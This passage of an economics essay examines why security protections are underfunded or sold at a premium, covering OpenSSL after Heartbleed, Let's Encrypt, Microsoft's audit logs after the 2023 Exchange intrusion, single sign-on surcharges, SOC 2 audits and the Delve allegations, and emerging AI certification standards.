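Private companies enforce these rules as a minimum standard. A safer web makes a browser more useful, so its maker has a reason to police certificate authorities, and the authorities bear most of the cost of compliance. This arrangement addresses the weakest-party problem, which individual buyers could not do because no single bank could raise the standards of an authority it had never used.

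### The code behind the encryption

OpenSSL is a software library, which is code that developers use in their programs instead of writing their own. Schneier recounts in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that in 2011, a German graduate student who worked on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer made a mistake that a British consultant then approved. The mistake let an attacker send a server a short message and claim that it was much longer. The server would fill out its reply with whatever was next to the message in its memory, which might include passwords. This flaw, known as Heartbleed, affected software on half a million websites, and nobody reported it until 2014.

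Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances that April in an essay that Zeus News republished. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. OpenSSL also earned money from contracts, though never more than $1 million a year. The magazine acmqueue calculated that the donations alone would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code. One developer worked on OpenSSL without another full-time job, and Marquess thought it needed at least six.

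The customers behind those contracts wanted particular features, and with very few exceptions they did not pay for the code review or routine maintenance that might have caught the flaw. US Defense Department agencies had contributed substantial sums over a decade to certify OpenSSL under a federal standard, but Marquess thought this did nothing for the overall quality of the code. More contracts of this kind would not have solved OpenSSL's problem, because it already had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on.

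Free riding explains only part of the neglect. In Varian's model, the user with the most to gain still pays out of self-interest, and a large bank or cloud company could easily have justified hiring one developer. Perhaps few of these companies had noticed how small the OpenSSL team was.

### Whether the rescue money lasted

After the news broke, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000 in a week. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, agreed to give $300,000 each over three years, according to an article that LXer shared. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to distribute industry money. The initiative paid for a security audit of OpenSSL and for two developers to work on it full-time for three years. It also funded other neglected projects, such as the encryption program GnuPG, as the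 Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* describes.

The project always regarded this as a stopgap, according to a financial account by OpenSSL (2023). Sponsorship continued but was too small and irregular to hire people on. Since 2020, the project's main income has come from support contracts, which companies buy to get technical help, fixes for old versions, or a federal security certificate for OpenSSL in their own name. By August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight full-time workers, so OpenSSL had exceeded Marquess's target.

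That funding has continued. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026), which sells the contracts, came close to breaking even in 2025 without donations. A separate nonprofit, the OpenSSL Foundation (2024), says gifts from Bloomberg, Microsoft and other sponsors helped it hire more staff. In 2025, the two organizations made 49.9% of the recorded changes to the code, other companies 29.5% and individuals 20.6%, according to OpenSSL's contributor statistics.

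OpenSSL now pays for shared maintenance by selling something that benefits only the buyer. This income has been more reliable than donations, but it would be at risk if those customers moved to another library. ISRG is helping to develop Rustls, a library that avoids a common class of memory errors, and hopes it will replace OpenSSL.

Projects without a similar product to sell still need grants. In 2026, Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation program, funded a security team for code written in PHP, a common web programming language. The money came from a $12.5 million round for open-source security, according to MyVaultCMS (2026). The team has a lot of work because AI tools are finding real flaws faster than before, and the people who must fix those flaws also have to deal with many poor AI-written reports.

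### Why certificates were easier to fund than code

Cost does not explain the difference. At $200,000 each, the six developers Marquess wanted would have cost $1.2 million a year, less than half of what ISRG spent in 2018. Either sum would have been small for the technology companies that depended on the work.

Browser makers were in a much better position to improve certificates than OpenSSL's code. A browser checks a site's certificate on each visit, and its maker can reject a certificate authority with little harm to its own business. The browser can't similarly check whether anyone has recently reviewed the code on the site's server. A rule requiring reviews would not have supplied the reviewers either. A company that sells certificates will usually meet a stricter standard to stay in business, but an unpaid volunteer can quit. Somebody had to pay for OpenSSL's maintenance, and until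 Heartbleed, companies either gained too little from doing so or didn't know that they gained enough.

### Whether Let's Encrypt depended on unusual donors

Let's Encrypt depended on a few unusual supporters for its launch, and it may have been lucky to have them. If so, other free safety features can't count on similar help. The first sponsors were Mozilla, EFF, the network equipment maker Cisco, the content delivery company Akamai, and IdenTrust, an existing certificate authority. Mozilla, Cisco and Akamai all supply things that people use more when they trust the web, so they probably had some commercial interest in the project, while EFF had a public mission.

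IdenTrust's involvement is harder to explain. It vouched for Let's Encrypt with its own signature, so browsers accepted the new certificates at once. Buying an already trusted signing key would have cost an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Josh Aas, who runs ISRG, recalled that the arrangement had no precedent, that IdenTrust had little obvious reason to consider it, and that Let's Encrypt could not have launched without it (ISRG, 2025).

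ISRG's funding has since broadened. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of it in 2018. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships made up 40% of its income, grants 24% and contributions 23%, though the categories may not match exactly between the two years. In November 2026, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency committed more than €1 million to help Let's Encrypt develop certificates that can withstand attacks by quantum computers, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026).

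Cloudflare's plans are stronger evidence against the objection. The company is building its own free public certificate authority, according to Linuxiac's *Cloudflare Is Building a Free Public CA to Rival Let’s Encrypt* (2026), although it had not begun issuing certificates by the end of September, according to ADSLZone's *Cloudflare quiere darte certificados HTTPS gratis* (2026). Cloudflare sells services to website owners, and certificates complement those services, so it could have a commercial reason to give certificates away. Free certificates may therefore stay available without the unusual donors who were needed to start a free authority.

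The software that manages the certificates has less secure funding. EFF maintains Certbot, a program that many sites use to obtain and renew certificates. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) reports that news about encryption algorithms created urgent work across the industry in December 2026, and that EFF was preparing Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains. Aas has warned that the better such automation works, the less people think about it, and the harder it may become to raise money for it.

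## Microsoft's security logs: a protection sold only to premium customers

Only Microsoft could record who had opened a mailbox on its servers, so nobody else could give those records away. A nonprofit was able to enter the market for website certificates and give them away because hundreds of organizations could issue them. Until 2023, Microsoft kept the most useful of its mailbox records for customers on its more expensive plans. It began including them in cheaper plans after Chinese spies read the email of senior US officials.

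### What an audit log records

An audit log is a list of what people and programs did on a computer system, and when. If a spy reads a diplomat's email through an unfamiliar program, the messages look the same afterwards, so a log entry may be the only trace. The diplomat's employer can use the log to learn that someone got in, which messages they opened and when they started, though the log doesn't keep the spy out.

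The log that mattered in 2023, MailItemsAccessed, tracks access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for companies and governments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks, re-enacted part of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log.

### How the State Department noticed

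When someone signs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's servers issue a token, which is data signed with a secret key to prove that the person has signed in. A hacking group linked to the Chinese government had obtained one of these keys, so it could forge tokens without stealing anyone's password. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use it to get into government and company mailboxes too.

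The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of government officials and private experts. Starting in May 2023, the hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

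The State Department's security staff saw something odd on June 15. The next day, they received several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule they had written to search the MailItemsAccessed log for unusual activity. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft, which then traced the other victims.

The department had the log because it paid for Microsoft's G5 government licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought the equivalent. But the department also needed its staff, who had spent three years studying suspicious access to mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed this huge log in detail and that smaller ones would find it difficult. So free logs probably would not have helped many other victims discover the hackers themselves.

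The premium logs would have helped much more with the investigation afterwards. On June 23, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it had been hacked, and initially said the hackers had taken data on June 21. Later records showed that the hackers had been inside the system since June 6. Microsoft switched on the premium logs for Commerce, but they covered only activity from then on, because Microsoft had not collected the data while Commerce lacked the licence. Britain's cybersecurity agency had the same trouble checking what Microsoft told it about British victims.

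Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Under Fire After Hacks of State and Commerce Departments* (2023) reports that a private investigator also failed to trace the hackers. Steven Adair, who runs the security firm Volexity, tried to find out how they had read the email of a client's employee who worked on human rights. The client didn't have the premium plan, and Adair found nothing.

The State Department's licence thus helped 21 other organizations that had not paid for it, much as in Varian's strongest-party case. Customers have no financial reason to consider this benefit to others when they choose a plan, so too few may buy the premium one.

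### What Microsoft made free

On July 19, 2023, eight days after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would give its standard customers more logs at no extra cost. The announcement, *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, promised detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data that had previously required the premium tier. The change applied to government and commercial customers worldwide, starting in September. Microsoft also doubled the time it kept standard customers' logs by default, from 90 days to 180. According to its documentation, the longer period applied to logs created from October 17.

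A later list from Microsoft named 30 added logs, including MailItemsAccessed, and half of them covered chats and meetings in Teams. Microsoft tested the logs with a pilot group of US federal agencies for six months, then extended them to every federal agency that used its audit product, "regardless of license tier", as CISA announced. It turned the logs on automatically.

Microsoft still keeps premium customers' logs for longer, a year by default or up to ten years with an add-on, and lets them export the data faster. Redress Compliance, a software licensing consultancy, says the remaining gap is a common argument in 2026 for moving every employee to the expensive E5 plan.

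The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so 180 days of records would have covered this intrusion, though not a much slower one. Microsoft suspected that the theft of the key was connected to a 2021 break-in at the company. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), pointed out that customers with the cheaper E3 plan could check their logs only as far back as June 2023, and even E5 customers only to September 2022.

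### Government pressure and embarrassment

US officials had objected to Microsoft's charges for detailed logs since 2020, when another espionage campaign, carried out through SolarWinds software, was discovered. In November 2022, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, renewed a call for companies such as Microsoft to stop selling basic security features as add-ons, according to Nextgov's *CISA Director* (2022). When Microsoft agreed to change its policy the following July, Easterly said that CISA and Microsoft had worked on the change for over a year.

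Microsoft also said the decision came from a close partnership. Both had reason to prefer that account, since it made Microsoft look responsible and CISA effective. But the week before, a senior CISA official had told reporters that charging extra for such logs was "not yielding the sort of security outcomes that we seek", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft set to expand access to detailed logs*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft agreed after "days of withering criticism".

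The breach probably explains the timing, since more than two years of complaints had not changed the price and then it changed in eight days. CISA's earlier work probably shaped what Microsoft gave away, because the agency had already identified which logs its investigators needed. The talks might have produced the same result later without a breach, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft had agreed to a date.

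Embarrassment is also hard to separate from government pressure here, because the victims included government departments and much of the criticism came from officials. Microsoft could more easily have ignored a breach that affected only small charities.

No rule required Microsoft to provide the logs for free. The White House budget office had ordered federal agencies to keep certain logs, but that order applied only to the agencies and may have given them another reason to buy the premium plan. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board made a nonbinding recommendation for a minimum standard for all cloud providers, under which customers would get records of every access to their business data, including access by the provider, for at least six months at no extra charge.

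### The security work that no plan included

Making the logs free did not fix the failures that let the hackers in. Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand in its consumer system, but stopped entirely after this work contributed to a major outage. The system had no automatic way to replace keys and no alert for keys that were too old. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

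Customers could see which of Microsoft's plans included logs, but not how old the company's keys were. Key replacement was therefore a credence good, and customers couldn't get more of it by buying a more expensive plan. This gave Microsoft a much clearer sales reason to build premium logs than to finish replacing its keys.

Senator Ron Wyden went further and argued that Microsoft had an incentive to sell insecure products and then charge customers for security add-ons. The concern is reasonable, since Microsoft's security business was worth more than $15 billion. But the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority, which is different from leaving products insecure in order to sell the fix. There is a much stronger case that Microsoft deliberately withheld the logs, because it had already built them.

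### Why a seller withholds a cheap protection

A vendor would like to charge large companies more than small ones, but it usually can't tell what each customer would pay. It can instead sell two versions, with the cheaper one missing a feature that large companies badly need. Economists call this customer segmentation.

Suppose a vendor has 90 small customers and 10 large ones. A small customer would pay up to $1,000 a year for the software alone and $1,200 with logs. A large one would pay up to $2,000 for the software alone and $6,000 with logs, because its auditors insist on them. Supplying logs costs the vendor $20 per customer.

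If the vendor sells a single plan with logs, its best price is $1,200. Everyone buys, and the vendor keeps $118,000 after paying for the logs. If it sells a basic plan for $1,000 and a plan with logs for $5,000, small customers buy the basic plan, large customers buy the plan with logs, and the vendor keeps $139,800.

Withholding the logs therefore earns the vendor $21,800, although giving them to all the small customers would cost only $1,800. Each small customer would pay $200 for logs that cost $20 to provide, but the vendor won't offer them at that price because the large customers would switch to the cheaper plan. The logs are therefore underprovided even without counting any benefit to outsiders.

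The premium price does benefit small customers who have no use for logs. If the vendor had to include logs in every plan, it would raise the basic price from $1,000 to $1,200, and these customers would have to pay more or leave. The vendor could also withhold something else, such as longer storage, which Microsoft still reserves for its premium tier.

Logs can be cheap to supply and still not become a commodity. A customer who dislikes Microsoft's price can't buy the same logs from a competitor, and would have to move all its email to another provider. Competition can lower the price only if customers consider logs when they first choose an email service, but many don't learn which logs they lack until after a breach.

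### Surcharges for single sign-on

Single sign-on (SSO) lets employees use one login for all their work software. It leaves fewer passwords for hackers to steal, and when someone leaves, the company can cut off their access from one place. Many vendors offer it only in their top plans, a practice critics call the "SSO tax".

CISA held focus groups with vendors, auditors and small businesses to find out why small companies seldom used single sign-on. Its *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) reports that customers often had to buy a premium plan with features they didn't want, and sometimes had to pay for more users than they had. Vendors thought the price was justified. CISA recommended that they sell single sign-on separately from premium services and relax the minimum number of users.

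Small businesses faced other obstacles besides price. They lacked technical staff, and some had old software that didn't work with single sign-on. The focus groups could not show how much each obstacle mattered, so it is unclear how many more companies would use the feature if it were free.

Vendors mainly defend the surcharge by saying that customers need a lot of help setting up single sign-on. *The SSO Tax is Smart Business, and Bad Security* acknowledges that configuration can be "fiddly", but says the main reason for the surcharge is segmentation. CISA's interviews partly back the vendors, since even experienced customers had needed to contact support many times. However, customers blamed much of this on vague and inaccurate instructions, which the vendors could improve.

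Support costs also don't explain why vendors charge by the user. In 2023 the website sso.tax, which lists these surcharges, gave the price of the note-taking service Notion as $8 per user a month without single sign-on and $15 with it. A company with 100 employees would pay an extra $8,400 a year, ten times as much as a company with ten, although connecting its login system is hardly ten times as much work. Part of the surcharge pays for other features in the higher plan. The site's author accepts a small charge for maintenance and leaves out vendors that add only 10%.

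Mitchell (2020), in *Site of Shame*, defended the vendors on different grounds, arguing that they reserve single sign-on for more expensive plans because they know companies with revenue and staff need it. That may be sound business, but needing single sign-on is an unreliable sign of wealth. A clinic with six employees and thousands of patient records may need it as much as a bank does.

The US National Security Agency and CISA said in 2023 that every software plan sold to businesses should include single sign-on. The website sso.tax still lists more than a hundred vendors that charge extra for it, with several entries from 2026. Officials who wanted wider access to email logs could focus on Microsoft, and a scandal helped them. They have had much less leverage over a hundred smaller software companies.

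### Security controls in AI plans

Some AI companies also charge business customers much more for single sign-on. In March 2026, Hatz.ai, which sells businesses access to AI models, charged $90 a month for its base plan and $450 for one with single sign-on, according to the website sso.tax. The AI marketing company Writesonic charged $199 without single sign-on and $1,500 with it in September 2025. Codeium, which made an AI coding assistant, told customers in 2024 to call for a price. The site lists only vendors with a surcharge, so these examples don't show how common the practice is among AI companies.

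Large customers are also asking AI companies for audit logs. Asplund reports in *Michael Grinich, CEO of WorkOS, on AI startups getting enterprise-ready at launch* that many companies relaxed their security rules to try AI tools in 2023 and 2024, but their IT departments have since reasserted control. To win these customers, AI startups now have to add single sign-on, audit logs and automatic updating of employee accounts. Grinich's company sells such features to startups, so he has an interest in describing the demand as urgent.

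This demand gives AI companies a reason to build the controls, but also to reserve them for expensive plans. The same incentives apply to administrator controls, such as a setting that stops employees from connecting a chatbot to company files, and to control over how long the AI company keeps conversations. Large companies often need these for legal reasons and will pay for them. The surcharges for single sign-on fit this pattern but are not evidence of how AI companies price the other controls.

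Audit logs are the closest parallel to the Microsoft case, because often only the AI company can record everything that happens inside its service. If a small clinic's AI assistant sent patient records to a stranger and the clinic's plan included no log, the clinic would be in the Commerce Department's position. Upgrading to a better plan afterward would not show what the assistant had already sent.

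## SOC 2 reports: what happens when audits compete on price

A small clinic can't inspect the software company that stores its patient records, but it can ask the company for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The report is an attestation, a signed document in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's security controls meet stated criteria. One such control is a rule that a second person must approve every change to the software. Companies can now get a report faster and more cheaply than they used to, partly because software does much of the paperwork. Some auditors suspect that their cheapest competitors have also stopped checking very much.

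### Who pays for the report and who relies on it

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US accounting profession's main body, writes the criteria. Only a firm of certified public accountants may sign the report. The process usually goes like this:

1. The software company decides which of its systems the report will cover. Security is compulsory, and it can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing.
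2. It describes those systems and states in writing that its controls meet the criteria.
3. It chooses and pays an accounting firm, which decides what to test. To check that former employees lose their access, an auditor might pick 25 of the 200 people who left and look up when their accounts closed.
4. The firm writes an opinion and lists any failures it found. A Type 1 report covers how the company designed its controls, as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.
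5. The company shows the report to customers, usually in confidence.

A clinic that buys software relies on the vendor's SOC 2 report, but the vendor pays for it, and the clinic's patients have probably never heard of it. Some vendors want an auditor to find their weaknesses, but many just need a clean report to close a sale. An auditor who finds a serious problem gives the paying client bad news that mostly benefits the clinic and its patients.

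Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* describes similar problems with SAS 70, an earlier kind of report that companies misused. The AICPA issued SAS 70 in 1992 to help auditors examine controls that could affect customers' financial statements. Software companies began advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although it was neither a certification nor a security standard, and they could choose which controls the auditor looked at. SOC 2 replaced it for security in 2011 and set criteria that every company must address. But the company still picks the auditor and decides which systems the auditor examines, so it can leave out its weakest ones.

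*SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that large buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 when choosing suppliers. Yet Zeltser writes that just having a report no longer distinguishes a company. The report has become a commodity feature, and an unusually thorough one gains a company little, because buyers' questionnaires often have only a single checkbox for it.

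### How compliance software cut the cost

Preparing for an audit used to mean collecting dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Companies such as Vanta and Drata now sell software that connects to a client's systems and gathers much of this evidence automatically. This can improve an audit as well as speed it up. For example, if 200 employees have left a company and the software can read the list of closed accounts, the auditor can check all 200 instead of a sample of 25.

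According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the usual SOC 2 process takes six to twelve months, but the compliance startup Delve promised the same result in days. In DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), an anonymous customer says the company first asked for $15,000, came down to $13,000 during the call, and dropped to $6,000 when the customer seriously considered a competitor. For that price, Delve also offered certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses. Spending the entire $6,000 on the test would have paid the hackers $30 an hour and left nothing for either audit. The customer says the test never happened.

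Delve's salespeople also promised that the client would have to do only 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. That is a sales claim, and the prices come from one unhappy customer, so none of these figures is a market average.

A cheap audit can still be good. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $20,000, of which $12,000 pays for gathering evidence and $8,000 for designing tests and judging the results. If software cuts the cost of gathering evidence to $2,000, an auditor can charge $10,000 for work that is just as good. An auditor who charges $6,000 is either spending less on testing too or selling at a loss. A clinic comparing two real reports would struggle to tell whether an auditor had saved money by using software or by testing less.

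### The auditors' warnings and the vendors' reply

In February 2026, several auditors argued in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, that competition was now reducing the testing itself. Dozens of software vendors had entered the market, and some promised results in weeks or even hours. Most vendors can't sign reports, so some send their clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Marketing for these referrals sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

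Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some of these reports that any five would be identical except for the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, complained that vendors were trying to dictate how auditors work without understanding the standards auditors must follow. An auditor in a hurry may just ask the client whether a control works and write down the answer. Auditors may also lose their independence if they accept an impossible deadline, or if a vendor that sends them clients has already promised those clients a good result.

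The vendors replied, with some justification, that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more companies. A ten-person startup that could not afford an audit used to offer its customers no independent check, and even a modest audit might push it to close old accounts and turn on two-step login. The auditors who complained also have a financial interest, since they sell the more expensive version. But wider access only helps customers if someone does the checking, and the vendors' argument is not evidence that anyone does.

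### The accusations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In December 2025, a few hundred of its clients received an email claiming that their audit reports were fraudulent and that Delve had exposed them through a public Google spreadsheet. Someone at one of those clients compared notes with people at others and published the results under the name DeepDelver. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* dates the post to March 18, 2026.

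DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that accounting firms then signed them. The post claimed that two audit firms had handled more than 99% of clients in the previous six months. It also accused Delve of supplying minutes for board meetings that never took place. According to WeMoral, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

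Delve denied the allegations on March 20, saying that it did not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors gave the final opinions, and that clients could bring their own auditor, TechInformed reported. Four days later, it offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests. In early April, it added that it had "never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance (2026). By then, Delve had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed it. Y Combinator also removed Delve from its directory.

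Delve's denial doesn't settle whether the auditors tested anything, because independent auditors could have signed every report without doing so. But Infinity Compliance describes the leaked documents as drafts, so the shared text might have been a template that auditors later completed with their own findings. The signed versions would be better evidence than the drafts.

DeepDelver's anonymity makes the account harder to check, and Delve blamed jealous competitors. But the account is more believable because it embarrasses DeepDelver's own employer. Staff there noticed warning signs during the sale but wanted to get the job done quickly, and they adopted security policies they knew to be false because correcting them would have taken a week. Some of Delve's clients may therefore have received roughly what they wanted, while the clients' own customers, who trusted the reports, would have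 borne much of the risk.

WeMoral mentions that a class action followed, but no court appears to have ruled on the allegations. The accounting profession has tightened its checks on auditors. Accounting firms already must undergo peer review, in which another firm inspects a sample of their work. In May 2026, the AICPA told these reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). If a firm seems to work implausibly fast, the reviewer may need to compare about five of its audits. Audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. So if the signed Delve reports matched as closely as the leaked ones, the auditors would have a serious problem even if nobody had invented any evidence.

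Accounting firms generally choose and pay their peer reviewers, which weakens peer review. The AICPA partly makes up for this by having its own experts re-examine some reviews. Zeltser did not know of any firm that had been disciplined for a lax SOC 2 examination.

### Why a sound audit might not have stopped the LiteLLM malware

LiteLLM makes an AI gateway, software that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one connection. Delve had handled its earlier certification, according to a TechCrunch story that TechInformed cites. On March 24, 2026, six days after the accusations against Delve appeared, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM's free software package that stole passwords and access keys. Both were available for about 40 minutes. A week later, developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. That rate would mean about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes,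 although many would be of older, safe versions.

The attack on LiteLLM is weak evidence that Delve's audits were worthless, despite its timing. The attackers got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM used to scan its code for security problems. An auditor would normally count such a scanner in a company's favor. Attackers planted malicious code in Trivy on March 19, so an audit that ended in December would have found nothing wrong with it.

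A good auditor might still have limited the damage. LiteLLM said it had kept long-lived publishing passwords where the Trivy scanner could reach them and had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, so its systems could pick up a malicious release. SOC 2 criteria cover system access and supplier management, so an audit could have examined both weaknesses. But LiteLLM's paid cloud service did not depend on the malicious packages and was unaffected. If its SOC 2 report covered only that service, even a good auditor would have had no reason to examine how the company published its free software.

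### Better evidence on auditors' incentives

No one seems to have published a comparison of data breaches at companies with cheap and expensive SOC 2 reports. Researchers have studied the same conflict of interest more carefully in other markets, where someone could check the inspectors' findings.

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomized trial of 473 factories with the state's pollution regulator. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.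 The remaining factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The more honest audits also led factories to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

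The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the fees or the repeat measurements. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas only customers can penalize a software company for a bad SOC 2 report.

Paying auditors more would probably not be enough to make them stricter. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, which left little room to compete on price, so they competed on leniency instead. The study was not a randomized trial, and garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways, but one would expect garages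 to lose these customers if drivers were shopping for a pass. A minimum price for SOC 2 audits could likewise raise auditors' pay without making them less lenient.

Lax certification can also attract the wrong applicants. TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to show that they handled personal information responsibly. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites with the seal to other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that downloaded sites' programs to look for spyware and gave sites new email addresses to see how much spam arrived. In that data, about 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Dishonest sites have more to gain from a seal because their reputations won't bring in visitors, and a lax certifier doesn't turn them away.

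In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

SOC 2 probably doesn't attract bad companies in the same way, because large buyers demand a report from nearly everyone. Careful and careless companies both get one, so having a report reveals little about how careful a company is. Buyers can learn more from the auditor's name. Jeff Cook, an auditor who spoke to the Journal of Accountancy, said a report is worthless if the client's business partner rejects it, and an experienced partner can often spot a template. This gives auditors who serve banks a good reason to protect their reputations, but it gives much less protection to a clinic that has no security staff to read the report.

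### Who should choose and pay the auditor

A SOC 2 system modeled on Gujarat's would have someone other than the software company assign the auditor, pay a set fee and repeat some of the tests. The company's customers are the obvious candidates, since they want an accurate report. Suppose 300 customers rely on one company's report, and a thorough audit would cost $15,000 more than a superficial one. Many of them would gladly pay a $50 share, but no single customer would pay the full $15,000. This is the free-riding problem from Varian's model, and it may explain why buyers have let the seller pay for the audit.

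Large buyers could get around this problem without paying anything directly. A group of banks could publish a list of auditors whose reports they accept and drop any firm whose work fails a repeat test. Browser makers already do something similar with certificate authorities. Banks would find this harder because SOC 2 reports are confidential and each bank sees only its own suppliers' reports, whereas a browser receives every certificate it relies on.

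The AICPA is considering a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating firms a badge. The AICPA knows the standards well and could compare reports across clients, but its members include the auditors it would have to exclude. A badge that nearly every firm could get would soon have the same problem as the reports. The question of who picks the auditor also arises when the law requires an audit, as Illinois will for the largest AI developers from 2028.

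### What this means for AI certificates

The current SOC 2 criteria, set out in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023), barely deal with AI. None of the 33 criteria that apply to every security report mentions it. An auditor can still examine an AI product under general criteria, such as those on spotting new weaknesses or controlling changes to software. But no criterion specifically requires evidence that, for example, a chatbot keeps patient records private when someone tries to trick it, so a company could get a clean SOC 2 report without anyone having tested this.

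In October 2026, the AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria that adds guidance on manipulated prompts, poisoned training data, model monitoring and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The public can comment until January 15, 2027, and the new version would apply to audits that begin on or after December 31, 2027. In November, the AICPA asked for comments on how companies should describe the systems their reports cover (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Clearer descriptions could help a buyer notice that a company has left its AI model out.

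The AI additions will appear as "points of focus", considerations that help an auditor apply a criterion. Under the current rules, an auditor doesn't have to assess each one separately. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a careful auditor will probably use the new points to design tests, but a careless one may be able to skip most of them.

Companies that want a certificate specifically for AI can get one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, consider their effects on individuals and society, and keep improving its procedures. The requirement to consider outsiders goes beyond what most customers would ask for. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it does not mean any particular model has passed a safety test. A company could assess the risk that its chatbot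 gives dangerous medical advice and document a plan, yet the chatbot could still give such advice fairly often.

As with SOC 2, the certified company chooses and pays the certifier. National accreditation bodies supervise certifiers that seek accreditation, which is a check somewhat like peer review. DeepDelver's accusations also covered ISO 27001 certificates, which work in much the same way, so if the accusations are true, this check can fail. As long as ISO/IEC 42001 remains optional, it could attract companies that want to look responsible more than companies that are responsible, as TRUSTe's seal did. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

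The Gujarat reform would also be harder to apply to this kind of certificate. An engineer could return to a factory, measure the smoke again and compare the two numbers. Whether a company has a suitable AI policy can't be measured that way, so two honest auditors might disagree. Repeat checks would work better if certificates included results others could reproduce, such as how often a named version of a chatbot reveals private records under a fixed set of attacks.

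The AICPA is trying a different approach with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Their joint certification offers an independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot, and the partners expect a full launch in early 2027. Linking certificates to insurance could improve auditors' incentives. An insurer that relies on a lax audit will charge too little and then have to pay the claims, so it would have a reason to choose strict auditors, at least for harms that lead to claims.

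## Content filters for language models that are sold cheaply or given away

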